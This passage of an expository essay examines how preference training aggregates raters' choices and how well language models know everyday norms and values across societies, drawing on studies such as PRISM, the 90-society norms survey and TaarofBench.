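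The example of the three drafts already violates the majority condition, since the majority on each pair gives the order X, Y, Z. Borda count always meets the Pareto condition, so a reward model that could score each reply freely would meet it too. But a reward model has to generalise, and Ge and colleagues prove that it can then violate the condition. They study models that score a reply by a weighted sum of its features. For Bradley-Terry and a broad family of similar methods, they construct cases in which everyone prefers a to b but the model scores b higher. This can happen because the same weights have to fit all the comparisons, so improving the fit on other pairs can reverse the order of a pair on which everyone agrees.

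This proof shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are. Real reward models are also usually more flexible than a weighted sum, though Halpern and colleagues report that later work found the same failure in richer models. The failure is avoidable even with a weighted sum, because Ge and colleagues found a rule that satisfies both conditions in that setting. But they designed the rule for complete rankings, and most datasets contain only scattered pairwise comparisons.

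The comparison with voting also has limits. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can produce endless replies and changes as developers train it. Großmann (2026) objects in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that appealing to a fair process only moves the difficulty, because somebody still has to define what makes a process fair. He is right, but moving it can still help, because people can argue about a rule once a company has published it, which they can't do while even the company's own engineers haven't noticed it.

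### How far average welfare can fall

A rule could break some of these conditions and still leave people fairly well off. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure users' loss of utility directly. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio, across populations of users, of the highest average utility any model could give them to the average utility the trained model gives them. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means users might get only half the average utility that was possible.

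They assume that utilities run from 0 to 1 and that each rater chooses according to a Bradley-Terry formula, using her own utilities multiplied by β. As before, β measures how reliably she picks the better option. For large β, their bounds are roughly as follows.

| Method | If training may change the model freely | If the model must stay close to its starting point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any method, with one comparison per rater | At least β/2 | At least β/2 |
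| Nash learning from human feedback | β/2 | β/2 |
| Standard preference training | Between β and a multiple of β² | At least exponential in β, and unlimited for some ways of choosing pairs |

Standard preference training here includes both training with a separate reward model and direct preference optimisation, a popular method that doesn't use one. Nash learning, which doesn't score each reply, looks for a mix of replies that no other mix would beat, on average, in head-to-head comparisons.

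The exact lower limit for any method is (β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β). At β = 1, a rater picks a perfect reply over a worthless one 73% of the time, and the limit is 1.08, so a method could in principle guarantee about 92% of the best average. At β = 5, she picks the perfect reply more than 99% of the time, but the limit rises to 2.53 and the possible guarantee falls to about 39%. Better raters make the guarantee worse because they waver less over close choices, and that wavering reveals how close the choices are. If a rater always picks her favourite, her choices don't reveal whether she prefers it slightly or strongly.

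These bounds describe worst cases, and ordinary populations may do much better. The method with the best guarantee also does not necessarily give the best result every time. With the three drafts, Nash learning would always choose X, because X beats both of the others, and forty people would get the draft they like least. The bounds do show that more clicks of the same kind will not close the gap, since Gölz and colleagues already assume an unlimited number of raters.

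### Who does the judging

The methods above don't address how to choose the raters. Most feedback has come from crowdworkers, and until recently datasets included little information about who they were. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that developers could instead select raters the way organisers select a citizens' assembly, or let the people affected by a system elect representatives.

Late in 2023, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). The participants were born in 75 countries and included samples meant to match the census in Britain and the United States. They first described themselves and their values in a survey, then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Some conversations were on any subject they liked, some on their values and some on a controversial matter. Up to four models answered each opening message, and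 participants rated every answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

Model rankings depended on who was judging. One model ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia than it did overall, and another ranked seven places higher among those from Africa. Some of these shifts may be chance, since rankings based on 100 people at a time were very noisy. People's preferences differed even when they asked the same thing, such as whether God exists. In the American sample, when the most popular model appeared among the opening answers, it was the participant's top choice only 45% of the time.

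Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. When 100 American men chose, the population as a whole tended to end up with a worse model than when a representative group of 100 chose. When 100 white Americans chose, the population as a whole did slightly better, but people who were not white did worse.

PRISM's sample is biased towards white, Western and educated people, and all the participants spoke English. The ratings also reflect more than norms, because participants marked models down for refusing to answer and gave higher marks to longer replies.

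### Raters cannot choose what nobody shows them

If developers recruited raters from Osaka and showed them four American-style refusals, the raters could pick the least bad one, but their choices would not reveal what refusal they would have written themselves. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) found in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that something like this happens in practice.

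The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as for writing help or travel tips, with four possible replies to each. The researchers had prepared three of the replies to differ along one dimension of values. The analysis used two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study: traditional versus secular values, and survival (economic and physical security) versus self-expression. The researchers then had 21 models answer the same requests and used another model to classify the answers.

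People varied widely within every country, but the models barely varied. When answering in English, nearly all of them leaned towards secular and self-expression values, and their range covered only 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four replies to the same request, on average only 15% of the sets included a traditional reply. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional replies. This fits the earlier finding that models write more indirectly in Japanese than in English. However, most preference datasets are in English.

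To test whether this matters for training, Zhang and colleagues had a model act as a rater who always favoured one kind of value, such as traditional values, when choosing between replies to the opening messages from PRISM. They then trained other models on its choices with four standard methods. When the choices were among PRISM's original replies, which came from 21 different models, the trained models hardly moved towards the favoured value. The researchers then asked a single model to write four replies "that represent diverse values". With those replies, the fine-tuned models matched the favoured value better than the untrained model did in roughly 70–90% of comparisons.

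The models could already write traditional replies but usually did so only when asked. One extra sentence in a prompt removed much of the problem, which supports the case for preference training. However, the simulated rater was more consistent than any person, and the same model made the choices and judged the results.

Zhang and colleagues used the technique to build a new dataset, Community Alignment, which they compare with PRISM and the Anthropic dataset.

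| | Anthropic | PRISM | Community Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per rater | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

Many comparisons from each rater, and many raters for the same prompt, let developers tell whether a population is divided or indifferent. But the raters come from the same five countries as the survey, so none are from Japan. The replies may also differ in broad values without differing in etiquette. For example, all four replies could express traditional values and still open a refusal in a way that people in Osaka would not.

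### Are these only faults of pooling?

A defender of learning from people can accept nearly everything so far and still hold that preference data can represent norms. They could argue that the formula, the voting paradoxes and the 55–45 split are problems only because developers combine data from different groups, and that keeping the groups separate would solve them.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives a method that chooses replies according to the groups a user belongs to. It proves that the method achieves the best possible worst-case bound on distortion for every group at once, even when groups overlap. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite reply, and the model is free to give it, that group's distortion approaches 1. In a small test on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group's distortion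 was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning without groups.

The method requires developers to list the groups in advance and to know which of them each user belongs to, both in training and afterwards. To reach the same accuracy, a group that makes up 1% of raters needs a total sample about fifty times as large as a group that makes up half. If group membership is unrelated to people's preferences, conditioning on it does not improve the worst case.

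Someone therefore has to decide which groups matter. The worker in Osaka is Japanese, but she also belongs to a generation, a profession and a company, and any of these might predict the right refusal better than her nationality. Developers can use overlapping groups instead of picking just one, but they cannot condition on a group that nobody listed.

Grouping users also doesn't reveal which situation each rater had in mind. Suppose all the raters work in Osaka and see only the text of two refusals, one formal and one casual. Some imagine a distant department head and choose the formal draft, while others imagine a boss they have known for twenty years and choose the casual one. The clicks might again split 55 to 45, even though the raters belong to one community and agree completely about what each situation calls for. Describing the boss and the working relationship in the prompt would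 resolve the split, but developers would already have to know which facts about a situation make the norm apply, and that is a large part of what they hoped to learn from the raters.

The Oregon landlords are an even harder case for the defence because they all gave the same answer, so there was no disagreement to pool. A system conditioned on the group "Oregon landlords" would reproduce that answer perfectly and still miss what they believed about their peers.

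Developers could also ask about such beliefs by having raters say which draft they prefer and which their colleagues would expect. The Bradley-Terry formula works equally well for both questions. Community Alignment may capture some of these beliefs, since raters explained their choice in their own words for 44% of comparisons and could mention what other people would think. But raters can report an office's expectations only if they know that office, and recruiting by country, age and gender does not ensure that they do.

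## Testing whether a model knows a society's norms

Even if raters' choices don't capture a society's norms, a model may have learned them from its pretraining text. Researchers can test this by asking the model how acceptable people in that society would find an act, then comparing its answer with a survey of those people. Models predict survey answers very well for the United States but are much less accurate about how other societies differ.

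### Predicting American norms

The strongest evidence that AI systems can represent norms comes from Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*. They paired 37 behaviours with 15 situations to get 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. They had 555 Americans rate scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). Each person rated 50 scenarios, and each scenario received about 40 ratings. The researchers then asked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, to estimate the average rating Americans would give each scenario.

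GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in the average ratings. They differed from those ratings by a mean of 0.68 points, a smaller error than that of any of the 555 participants. Three later models came close to this result. Participants could answer only in whole numbers, but rounding the models' estimates in the same way changed the results little.

| Model | Average error in points | Participants beaten | Participants beaten after rounding |
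| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |

The comparison favours the models because they had to predict a group's average rating, while each person gave her own. Suppose four people rate eating on a bus at 3, 5, 7 and 9, which averages to 6. All four might know the average, but their ratings would still be one or three points from it because nobody asked them to predict it. A model that answers 6 would score better than all four without knowing any more than they do.

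Strimling and colleagues acknowledge the difference in tasks and reply that someone who rates an act as inappropriate is mostly reporting a standard she thinks others share, and only partly her own taste. That is plausible for laughing at a job interview, but the Oregon landlords' own attitudes differed sharply from what they believed about other landlords. *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), a follow-up from the same group, gives a better answer by comparing six models' estimates of the American norms with those of 320 people. The models clearly did better than the average person, so the difference in tasks can't explain their whole advantage.

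GPT-4.5 estimated that Americans would rate reading in church at 2.73, but they rated it at 6.43. The participants were probably thinking of hymn books and scripture, while the model's estimate would fit someone reading a novel during the sermon. Claude Sonnet 4 made nearly the same mistake, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a smaller one, and GPT-5's estimate was too high. All four models rated mumbling at the movies at least two points too low, perhaps because "mumble" sounds rude, even though speaking quietly in a cinema is considerate. All four also overestimated how acceptable people find kissing there. Films and novels might explain that, though the researchers call such explanations speculative.

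Some errors nearly disappeared in newer models. GPT-4.5 rated waving to a friend in one's own room 4.7 points too low, while the three later models were each off by about a point or less. But the models' errors were mildly correlated (0.29 to 0.60), so when one model misjudged a scenario, the others tended to misjudge it in the same direction.

These tests come closest to measuring what Bicchieri calls normative expectations. A person who can estimate what most Americans find acceptable has a good idea of what they would expect of her. The tests do not measure how often people actually do these things, or what people believe about one another's opinions, which the Oregon landlords' suspected norm depended on.

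Still, the result rules out the strongest form of the claim about alignment methods. The models were commercial products that had already gone through their developers' later training, and they still had detailed knowledge of one society's unwritten rules. Most of that knowledge presumably came from pretraining, although the experiment cannot show this. The narrower question of whether the models' knowledge of other societies' rules is equally good remains open.

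### Ninety societies

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tested four newer models against a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies. In that survey, described in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025), participants judged 150 scenarios that placed 15 behaviours, such as arguing, singing or using a mobile phone, in 10 situations. The scale ran from −2.5 to +2.5, and a typical scenario had 54 ratings per society. The researchers asked each model five times for the average rating that people from a named society would give each scenario, and averaged the answers.

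The comparison needs two measures because a model can misjudge how large cultural differences are and, independently, which societies are stricter. Compression, which measures the size of the differences, is the spread between societies in the model's estimates divided by the spread in the survey. A value below 1 means that the model makes societies look too similar. The cross-cultural correlation measures how well the model's estimates track which societies are stricter. It is 1 when the estimates rise and fall exactly in step with the survey, 0 when there is no linear relation, and −1 when they move exactly opposite to it. Three imaginary societies and one scenario show how the two measures can give different results.

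| | Society A | Society B | Society C | Compression | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Survey average | −1 | 0 | 1 | | |
| Estimates with the right order and half the spread | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Estimates with the right spread and the wrong order | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The four real models did poorly on both. The table gives averages over all the scenarios and the correlation across the 150 scenarios within each society, averaged over the 90 societies.

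| Model | Compression | Cross-cultural correlation | Correlation within a society |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

The last column fits the American result. The models predicted well which acts people in a given society find more or less acceptable. If most societies rank the scenarios similarly, the models could do this by giving roughly the same sensible answers for every society. The other two columns show that they predicted little beyond that ranking. Sampling error in the survey and variation in the models' answers account for a small part of the shortfall. After correcting for both, Eriksson and colleagues put compression at 0.47 to 0.54 and the correlation at 0.26 to 0.40.

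Compression can be reasonable, because someone who knows little about Algeria does best to guess close to the average for all societies. If guesses correlate 0.3 with the truth, squared error is lowest when the spread of the guesses is 0.3 times the true spread. By that standard, the models' guesses varied too much between societies, given how weakly they correlated with the truth.

In a scenario with a correlation of 0.3 and a compression of 0.47, the squared error is 1 + 0.47² − 2 × 0.3 × 0.47 = 0.94 times what it would be if the model gave every society the same number, leaving aside any error in the overall average. So varying the answer by society removes only about 6% of the error. Doubling every difference would bring the spread close to the survey's, but the error would rise to 1.32 times the same baseline. A developer therefore can't fix the problem by telling the model to exaggerate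 the differences. The weak correlation is a more serious problem than the compression, because it means the model often puts a society on the wrong side of the average.

The study doesn't establish whether the models lack the knowledge or the prompts failed to elicit it. It does rule out a general tendency to keep ratings close together, since within a society the models' ratings varied more across scenarios than people's did.

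### Which differences the models know

The average correlation was weak, but correlations varied widely between behaviours. GPT-5's cross-cultural correlation was 0.62 for kissing on the mouth, 0.58 for flirting and 0.42 for swearing, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The order of behaviours by correlation was much the same for the other three models.

People often object to kissing and flirting as vulgar. The survey asked respondents what someone who disapproved of a scenario would see as the main problem. The models did better on scenarios where more respondents chose "vulgar" over "inconsiderate" or "lacks sense", even after allowing for how much societies disagreed about the scenario. Eriksson and colleagues found this with GPT-5, registered the prediction in advance for the other three models, and confirmed it in all of them. They suggest that people write more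 explicitly about cultural differences in vulgarity, but they call this explanation provisional because it is based on only 15 behaviours.

If they are right, models learn the differences that people comment on. People warn travellers about kissing in public, but few write down where it is slightly odd to read a newspaper. It is unclear whether models would learn how to refuse a boss in Japan. They might learn some of it from the many texts on business etiquette, but the finer points may be among the implicit norms that nobody has put into words. None of the 15 behaviours is similar enough to refusing a boss to settle the question.

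The models also made larger errors in less developed societies. After the researchers removed each society's overall tendency to rate things high or low, error still fell as the Human Development Index rose, with correlations of −0.52 to −0.77 across the four models. Less developed societies also tended to have more unusual norms, which a generic guess will miss, and less contrast between their highest-rated and lowest-rated scenarios. Adjusting for both properties removed most of the link with development, and all of it for some models, so the larger errors don't necessarily mean that the models had read less about poorer countries. However, contrast and development are closely correlated, so the data can't cleanly separate their effects. Whatever the cause, people in less developed countries get less accurate estimates.

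### Asking in the local language

Those results came from English prompts, but earlier experiments had found that models write more indirectly in Japanese and express somewhat different values in Hindi. Eriksson and colleagues therefore repeated 30 scenarios for 16 societies, including Japan, in the languages of the original survey. The average correlations rose by 0.04 to 0.12, and the shortfall in spread shrank by 22% to 69%.

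Answers that varied more between societies were not always much more accurate about how those societies differed. Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest gain in spread, from 0.41 to 0.82, but its correlation rose only from 0.24 to 0.29. In another test, the researchers asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four countries' languages. Compared with English prompts, using each country's own language added differences that matched the survey better in two of the models but not in the other two.

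People in Algeria and Saudi Arabia had answered the same Arabic questionnaire, but none of the four models recovered the difference between the two countries, whether the prompt was in English or Arabic. This qualifies what the Japanese emails seemed to show. A model can use the language of a prompt to infer roughly where its user is, and Japanese narrows the location to more or less one country. Arabic, Spanish and English narrow it much less, and language can't distinguish two offices in the same city.

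### When nobody names a country

*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (Branco, Silva and colleagues, 2026) criticises tests of cultural knowledge for using phrases like "in Spain". People don't normally tell an assistant which country they are in, so these phrases give the model help that it would lack in ordinary use.

Eriksson and colleagues also gave the models their 150 scenarios without naming a society. Three of the four models gave answers closest to their own answers for the United States. For Claude Opus 4.6, Australia was closest and the United States second. Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom also ranked near the top.

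These default answers matched the models' picture of the United States better than they matched the country itself. When the researchers compared the answers with the survey, the real United States ranked between 4th and 24th out of 90, depending on the model. So the models apply to everyone something like their own picture of American norms, which Americans might not recognise in every detail.

### How the models compare with people

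The study has no human baseline for estimating foreign norms, so these results don't show that models know them less well than people do. Nobody asked Brazilians, for example, to estimate how Turks would rate arguing at a party, and most of them might do worse than GPT-5.

The study does compare the models with individual respondents, but each respondent rated scenarios for her own society. On average across the 90 societies, Claude Opus 4.6 came closer to a society's average ratings than 82% of its respondents did. The figure was 58% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 55% for GPT-5 and 46% for GPT-5.4. The figure varied between societies from 2% to 99%. As in the American study, the comparison favours the models, but GPT-5.4 still did worse than slightly more than half of the respondents, partly because it was too strict. It rated acts 0.64 points less acceptable on average than people did.

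The comparison that matters depends on who is using the assistant. An American writing to an office in Osaka knows little about its norms, so a model with a correlation of 0.3 may do better than his own guess. Someone who works in that office already knows what her boss expects, so the same model's advice could easily be worse than her own judgment.

Branco and colleagues describe TaarofBench (Sadr and others, 2025), a set of role-play scenarios about *taarof*, the Persian rituals of politeness. The models did worse than people at recognising when *taarof* was called for. The benchmark covers only one custom, and Branco and colleagues consider it too narrow to measure cultural alignment as a whole. For someone building an email assistant, though, it is more relevant than a rating of newspaper reading.

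### Who the survey covered, and when

The 90-society survey did not use representative samples, and students made up 70% of the average sample. But students gave nearly the same answers as everyone else, and when the researchers asked GPT-5 to predict students' ratings, its predictions still correlated with the students' answers at only 0.30. The samples' answers to three questions about values also matched representative surveys reasonably well, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.85 across countries. Representative data on everyday norms would be better, but the reliance on students is unlikely to explain most of the models' failure.

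Norms also change, and a model trained on decades of text might mix old rules with new ones. An earlier survey, from 2000 to 2003, covered 120 of the same scenarios in 26 of the same societies. Eriksson and colleagues asked the models to estimate the ratings for the present and for twenty years earlier. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the direction of change right for 65% of scenarios. The other models were right for between 46% and 52%, which is worse than the 56% they would have scored by always guessing that people had become more permissive. The two surveys sampled different people, so some of the measured change may not be real. Even so, a developer should hesitate before relying on these models to detect a change in norms, such as an office no longer expecting apologies.

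### The cultural map of values

Most research on whether models favour some cultures has asked about values rather than norms. It has also usually asked models for their own answers, whereas the studies of everyday norms asked models to predict how people would answer.

The best-known example uses a map devised by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. The map places each country according to its average answers to ten survey questions, on topics such as trust, the importance of God, national pride and abortion. Its two dimensions, which Zhang and colleagues also used, are survival versus self-expression values and traditional versus secular values. In *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024) put the same ten questions to five of OpenAI's GPT models. The models landed near English-speaking and Protestant European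 countries, and this result became standard evidence that language models have Western values.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the exercise with twelve models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Ten gave enough answers to place on the map, and all ten fell in the self-expression half. The ten included both Chinese and American models, so the general lean looks solid, at least in English.

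The exact positions were another matter. The researchers rephrased the instructions in 30 ways, using three tones and ten descriptions of the imagined respondent, and also repeated one version ten times to see how much the answers varied by chance. For each model and question they then calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between repeats + variation between wordings) / variation between models,

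where each variation is a standard deviation. Above 1, the noise in one model's answers is larger than the typical difference between models. That happened for 49 of the 117 combinations of model and question that produced usable answers, or 42%. Merely changing the tone of the instructions moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, about as far as some countries are from each other.

The 42% depends partly on how the ratio is calculated and which models are compared. Adding the two kinds of noise gives a larger total than the usual formula for independent errors. If repeats vary by 0.3, wordings by 0.5 and models by 0.8, the ratio is 1.0, but the usual formula would make it 0.73. The ratio could also be high when each answer was fairly stable, if all the models gave nearly the same answer to a question. Nine of the twelve models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, but larger models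 were not always more stable. GPT-4o exceeded the threshold on six of the ten questions, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini exceeded it on only two.

Refusals cause a different problem. Llama 3.1 8B did not answer the questions about homosexuality and abortion, however they were worded. AceGPT, a model built for Arabic, did not answer the one about national pride. These are among the questions that separate countries most clearly, so the more cautious a model is, the harder it is to tell which countries its answers resemble.

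### Small changes in the test

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found similar instability in five large models. They used 180 questions from international opinion surveys and changed only the format, by reversing the order of the options or asking for an option's text instead of its number. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation among the 15 countries in their data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

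They also tested whether a country's values on a few cultural dimensions predict its values on the others. When they grouped 65 countries by only a few of six dimensions, the groups were hardly closer to the full six-dimension grouping than random groups would be. A model that agrees with the Japanese about authority, for example, may not agree with them about anything else. The result was the same for the survey data from people as for the models' answers, so this caution applies to cultural surveys in general.

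Khan and colleagues retested a widely reported finding that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. The original researchers had made the model choose between the two. Khan and colleagues also got unequal values when they forced a choice, but when they added an option for no preference, GPT-4o chose it every time. Forced choices can still be informative, since some real decisions allow no neutral answer, but they don't show that the model would rank lives by nationality when it had an alternative.

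The way a model generates its answers also affects the results. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026), a small Mistral model answered questions from the World Values Survey after writing out its reasoning. When it chose words with some randomness, as most chatbots do, its average answers were about as close to Americans' as those of other Western countries. When it always chose the most likely next word, its average answers were further from Americans' than Iranians' were from Germans', and those two countries were the furthest apart of any in the comparison.

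The Mistral model's good result was partly misleading, because the model matched the average answers without reproducing how people combine opinions. People's answers to different questions are linked, so those who want religion to have a larger role in society may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický compared these links, and on that measure the Mistral model was much further from Americans than any two of the human populations were from each other.

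### Countries and other social groups

All of these comparisons treat a country as the unit of culture. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, tested how much that leaves out. They gave ten commercial models 47 questions from the European Social Survey, which about 50,000 people in 29 European countries and Israel had answered. They then scored how closely each model's answers agreed with each person's.

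People with more education, higher incomes and more prestigious jobs agreed with the models more. Muslims agreed less than any other social group in the study. The largest gap was between countries, with Swedes agreeing most and Bulgarians least, and adjusting for differences in the countries' social make-up hardly reduced it. Depending on the model, country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variation in individual agreement, roughly as much as, or more than, 15 social traits combined. Together, country and these traits explained between 28% and 43%.

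How much country mattered relative to the social traits depended on the questions. On a narrower questionnaire about personal values, country explained much less than the social traits for most of the models, but much more for Claude Opus 4.6. A developer who adapts an assistant to each country would therefore capture a real difference but still miss most of the variation between people's answers.

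An answer in the middle of the scale is never very far from anyone's, so a model can get a high agreement score partly by avoiding taking a position. This matters to anyone using the score to choose a model, because the highest scorer, Claude Opus 4.7, was one of two models that tended to answer in the middle.

Branco and colleagues object to such surveys altogether. They argue that a group's culture is whatever its members regard as theirs, which may have little to do with the education or class by which researchers sort survey answers. People in Portugal, for example, love fado music whatever their schooling. This is a reasonable objection to calling a score on ten questions "cultural alignment", but a weaker one to surveys of norms, because a norm depends partly on what people approve of.

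### What unreliable tests do to the dispute

When a critic reports that a model has Swedish values, or a developer reports that the latest version has moved closer to Japan, the result may reflect the tone of the prompt. With this many formats to choose from, either could honestly find one that supports their case. Random variation in the answers also weakens correlations with survey data, which understates the model's knowledge, and a tendency to choose the midpoint can make the model look more agreeable than it is.

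Instability alone does not prove that models lack a coherent grasp of culture, although some critics treat it as proof. If models play roles, as Leibo and colleagues suggest, their stated values should change when the prompt suggests a different speaker. Role-play does not so easily explain why reversing the list of options changes the answer, and such changes show that the test is picking up something other than values. Khan and colleagues say that their results do not make these evaluations fundamentally invalid. Researchers can reduce the problem by fixing the wording in advance, averaging over many prompts and reporting how much the answers vary.

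The studies of everyday norms are more trustworthy because they ask a model to estimate what other people said. That question has a right answer, and a model has no reason to refuse it to avoid seeming to take sides. Eriksson and colleagues also repeated part of their test with a more direct question and with a scale from 0 to 100. In every version and for every model, the estimates had at most 55% of the survey's spread, and the average correlation was never above 0.33.

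But a model that can estimate a norm when a researcher asks may not use that knowledge when it writes. If asked, it could correctly predict that a Japanese boss would dislike a blunt refusal, but it might still draft one for a worker who asks only for an email.

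## Adapting a model to a community

*Taarof*, the Persian system of ritual politeness, shows how a model can know a norm and still fail to act on it. People following taarof often say something other than what they mean. For example, a guest who wants food refuses it, and the host offers again. *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (2026) describes three rounds of this exchange, which any child raised in the culture would recognise. Similarly, when an Iranian taxi driver ends a ride with "be my guest this time", he expects the passenger to insist on paying, so a foreigner who thanks him and gets out has misunderstood the offer.

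Taarof fits Bicchieri's definition of a social norm well. The driver can safely make the offer because he expects the passenger to refuse it, and the passenger refuses because she knows what he expects. The norm's requirements also depend on the situation. An employee should at first decline coffee offered by her boss, but a chief executive should accept the traditional tea an employee has brought to a meeting, because declining could seem disrespectful.

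These scenes come from TaarofBench, a set of 450 scenarios that Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025) introduced in *We Politely Insist*. About 70% of the scenarios call for taarof and the rest for a direct reply. Each one gives the place, the two people's roles and some background, and the model answers the other person's opening line. The researchers first wrote down what Iranian etiquette expects, using academic and cultural sources, and GPT-4 then judged whether the model's answer met those expectations. They checked 50 of GPT-4's verdicts by hand and agreed with 94% of them.

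| Who answered | Correct when taarof was expected | Correct when it was out of place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five language models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The models did about as well as people with no Iranian background. The human figures are rough, since each group had only 11 people, and the models all date from 2024. A general politeness test would have missed the problem. A standard classifier rated 84.5% of Llama 3's replies as at least somewhat polite, but only 41.7% did what taarof required.

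The models did much better when the researchers translated the scenarios into Persian. DeepSeek V3's score on the scenarios that call for taarof rose from 36.6% to 68.6%, and GPT-4o's rose by 33 points. Translation does not change what a model has learned, so both must already have had much of the relevant knowledge. The English prompts had already set the scene in Iran, but removing that detail made little difference to the three larger models.

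### Teaching a model taarof

Sadr and colleagues then tried to improve Llama 3 8B, a small open model. Showing it 12 worked examples in the prompt raised its score on scenarios that call for taarof from 37% (29 of 78) to 58%. Training it to imitate good replies had about the same effect, at 59%. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies, raised the score to 79% (62 of 78).

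A standard method taught a small model most of a subtle custom with 532 training examples, which is good evidence against the claim that preference training cannot represent norms. But the training data included information that ordinary ratings leave out. Each example described the situation, and its label recorded whether the reply followed a particular Persian norm, so nobody had to guess why a rater preferred it.

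The test was also fairly similar to the training data. Its scenes were new, but they used the same 30 types of taarof, and GPT-4 wrote some of the training replies and judged the results. After preference training, the model still failed 8 of the 27 scenarios where taarof was out of place. Each test covered a single reply, so it could not show whether the model would stop refusing at the right point.

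### Naming the culture in the prompt

The easiest way to adapt a model to a community is to tell it to answer as a member of that community. Tao and colleagues found that OpenAI's models gave Western answers to ten questions about values. They also told the models to answer as an average person from each of 107 countries and territories. This reduced the average distance between GPT-4o's answers and a country's real position on the cultural map from 2.42 to 1.57. Answers moved closer for 71% of countries with GPT-4o, 78% with GPT-4 and 81% with GPT-4 Turbo.

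Despite the averages, telling GPT-4o to answer as someone from a particular country sometimes made its answers less like that country's. The prompt reduced the distance for Jordan from 4.10 to 0.36, but increased it for Finland from 0.20 to 2.43, although the model's default answers had matched Finland's almost exactly.

Newer models show similarly mixed results. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) gave eight models a questionnaire based on social psychologist Geert Hofstede's cultural dimensions. Naming a country brought the answers of seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, closer overall to those of the six target countries. DeepSeek V3.1's total distance fell by about 24%, while Llama 3.1's answers moved further away. Across all the models, the distance fell by 22% for India and 19% for Japan but rose by 14% for France. When told to answer as French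 people, all eight models gave answers closer to those of Americans.

Developers can also search automatically for prompts that work better. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) did this for open-weight models and tested the resulting prompts on countries left out of the search. The models matched those countries better on average, but still matched some of them poorly. A better prompt can help a model use what it has learned, but it can't add knowledge the model lacks. In the main test of the 90-society study, every question named the society, yet the models' answers still tracked the differences between societies only weakly.

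### When a country stands in for a person

A model told to answer as a Japanese person may produce a caricature. In Luther and Brown's test, models prompted for Japan gave surprisingly strict answers about company rules. Their answers also showed so little interest in free time that the models scored lower on indulgence than real Japanese respondents.

The taarof scenarios also elicited gender stereotypes from GPT-4o. It declined to try a female colleague's lunch on the grounds that Iranian norms made sharing food inappropriate "given our genders", and it insisted on paying for a woman's dinner because men customarily do. Taarof calls for a polite refusal in the first case and an offer to pay in the second, whatever the person's sex. A benchmark that checks only the action could mark both replies as correct, even though the same reasoning would produce wrong responses in other situations.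 GPT-4o's accuracy was 43.6% when the other person was a woman and 30.9% when the other person was a man.

A stereotype could be as awkward for the worker in Osaka as American bluntness. An assistant told only that she is Japanese might write a more elaborate apology than anyone in her office would send. Nationality is useful information, but it left most of the variation between people unexplained in Wightman and colleagues' European data.

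*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a general trade-off between locally accurate answers and varied ones. It also describes "steering vectors", adjustments to a model's internal activity. A single vector can shift answers towards local culture across several languages and tasks. This is more evidence that models hold cultural knowledge they don't use by default, but the developer still has to choose which culture to steer towards.

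### Language skill and cultural match

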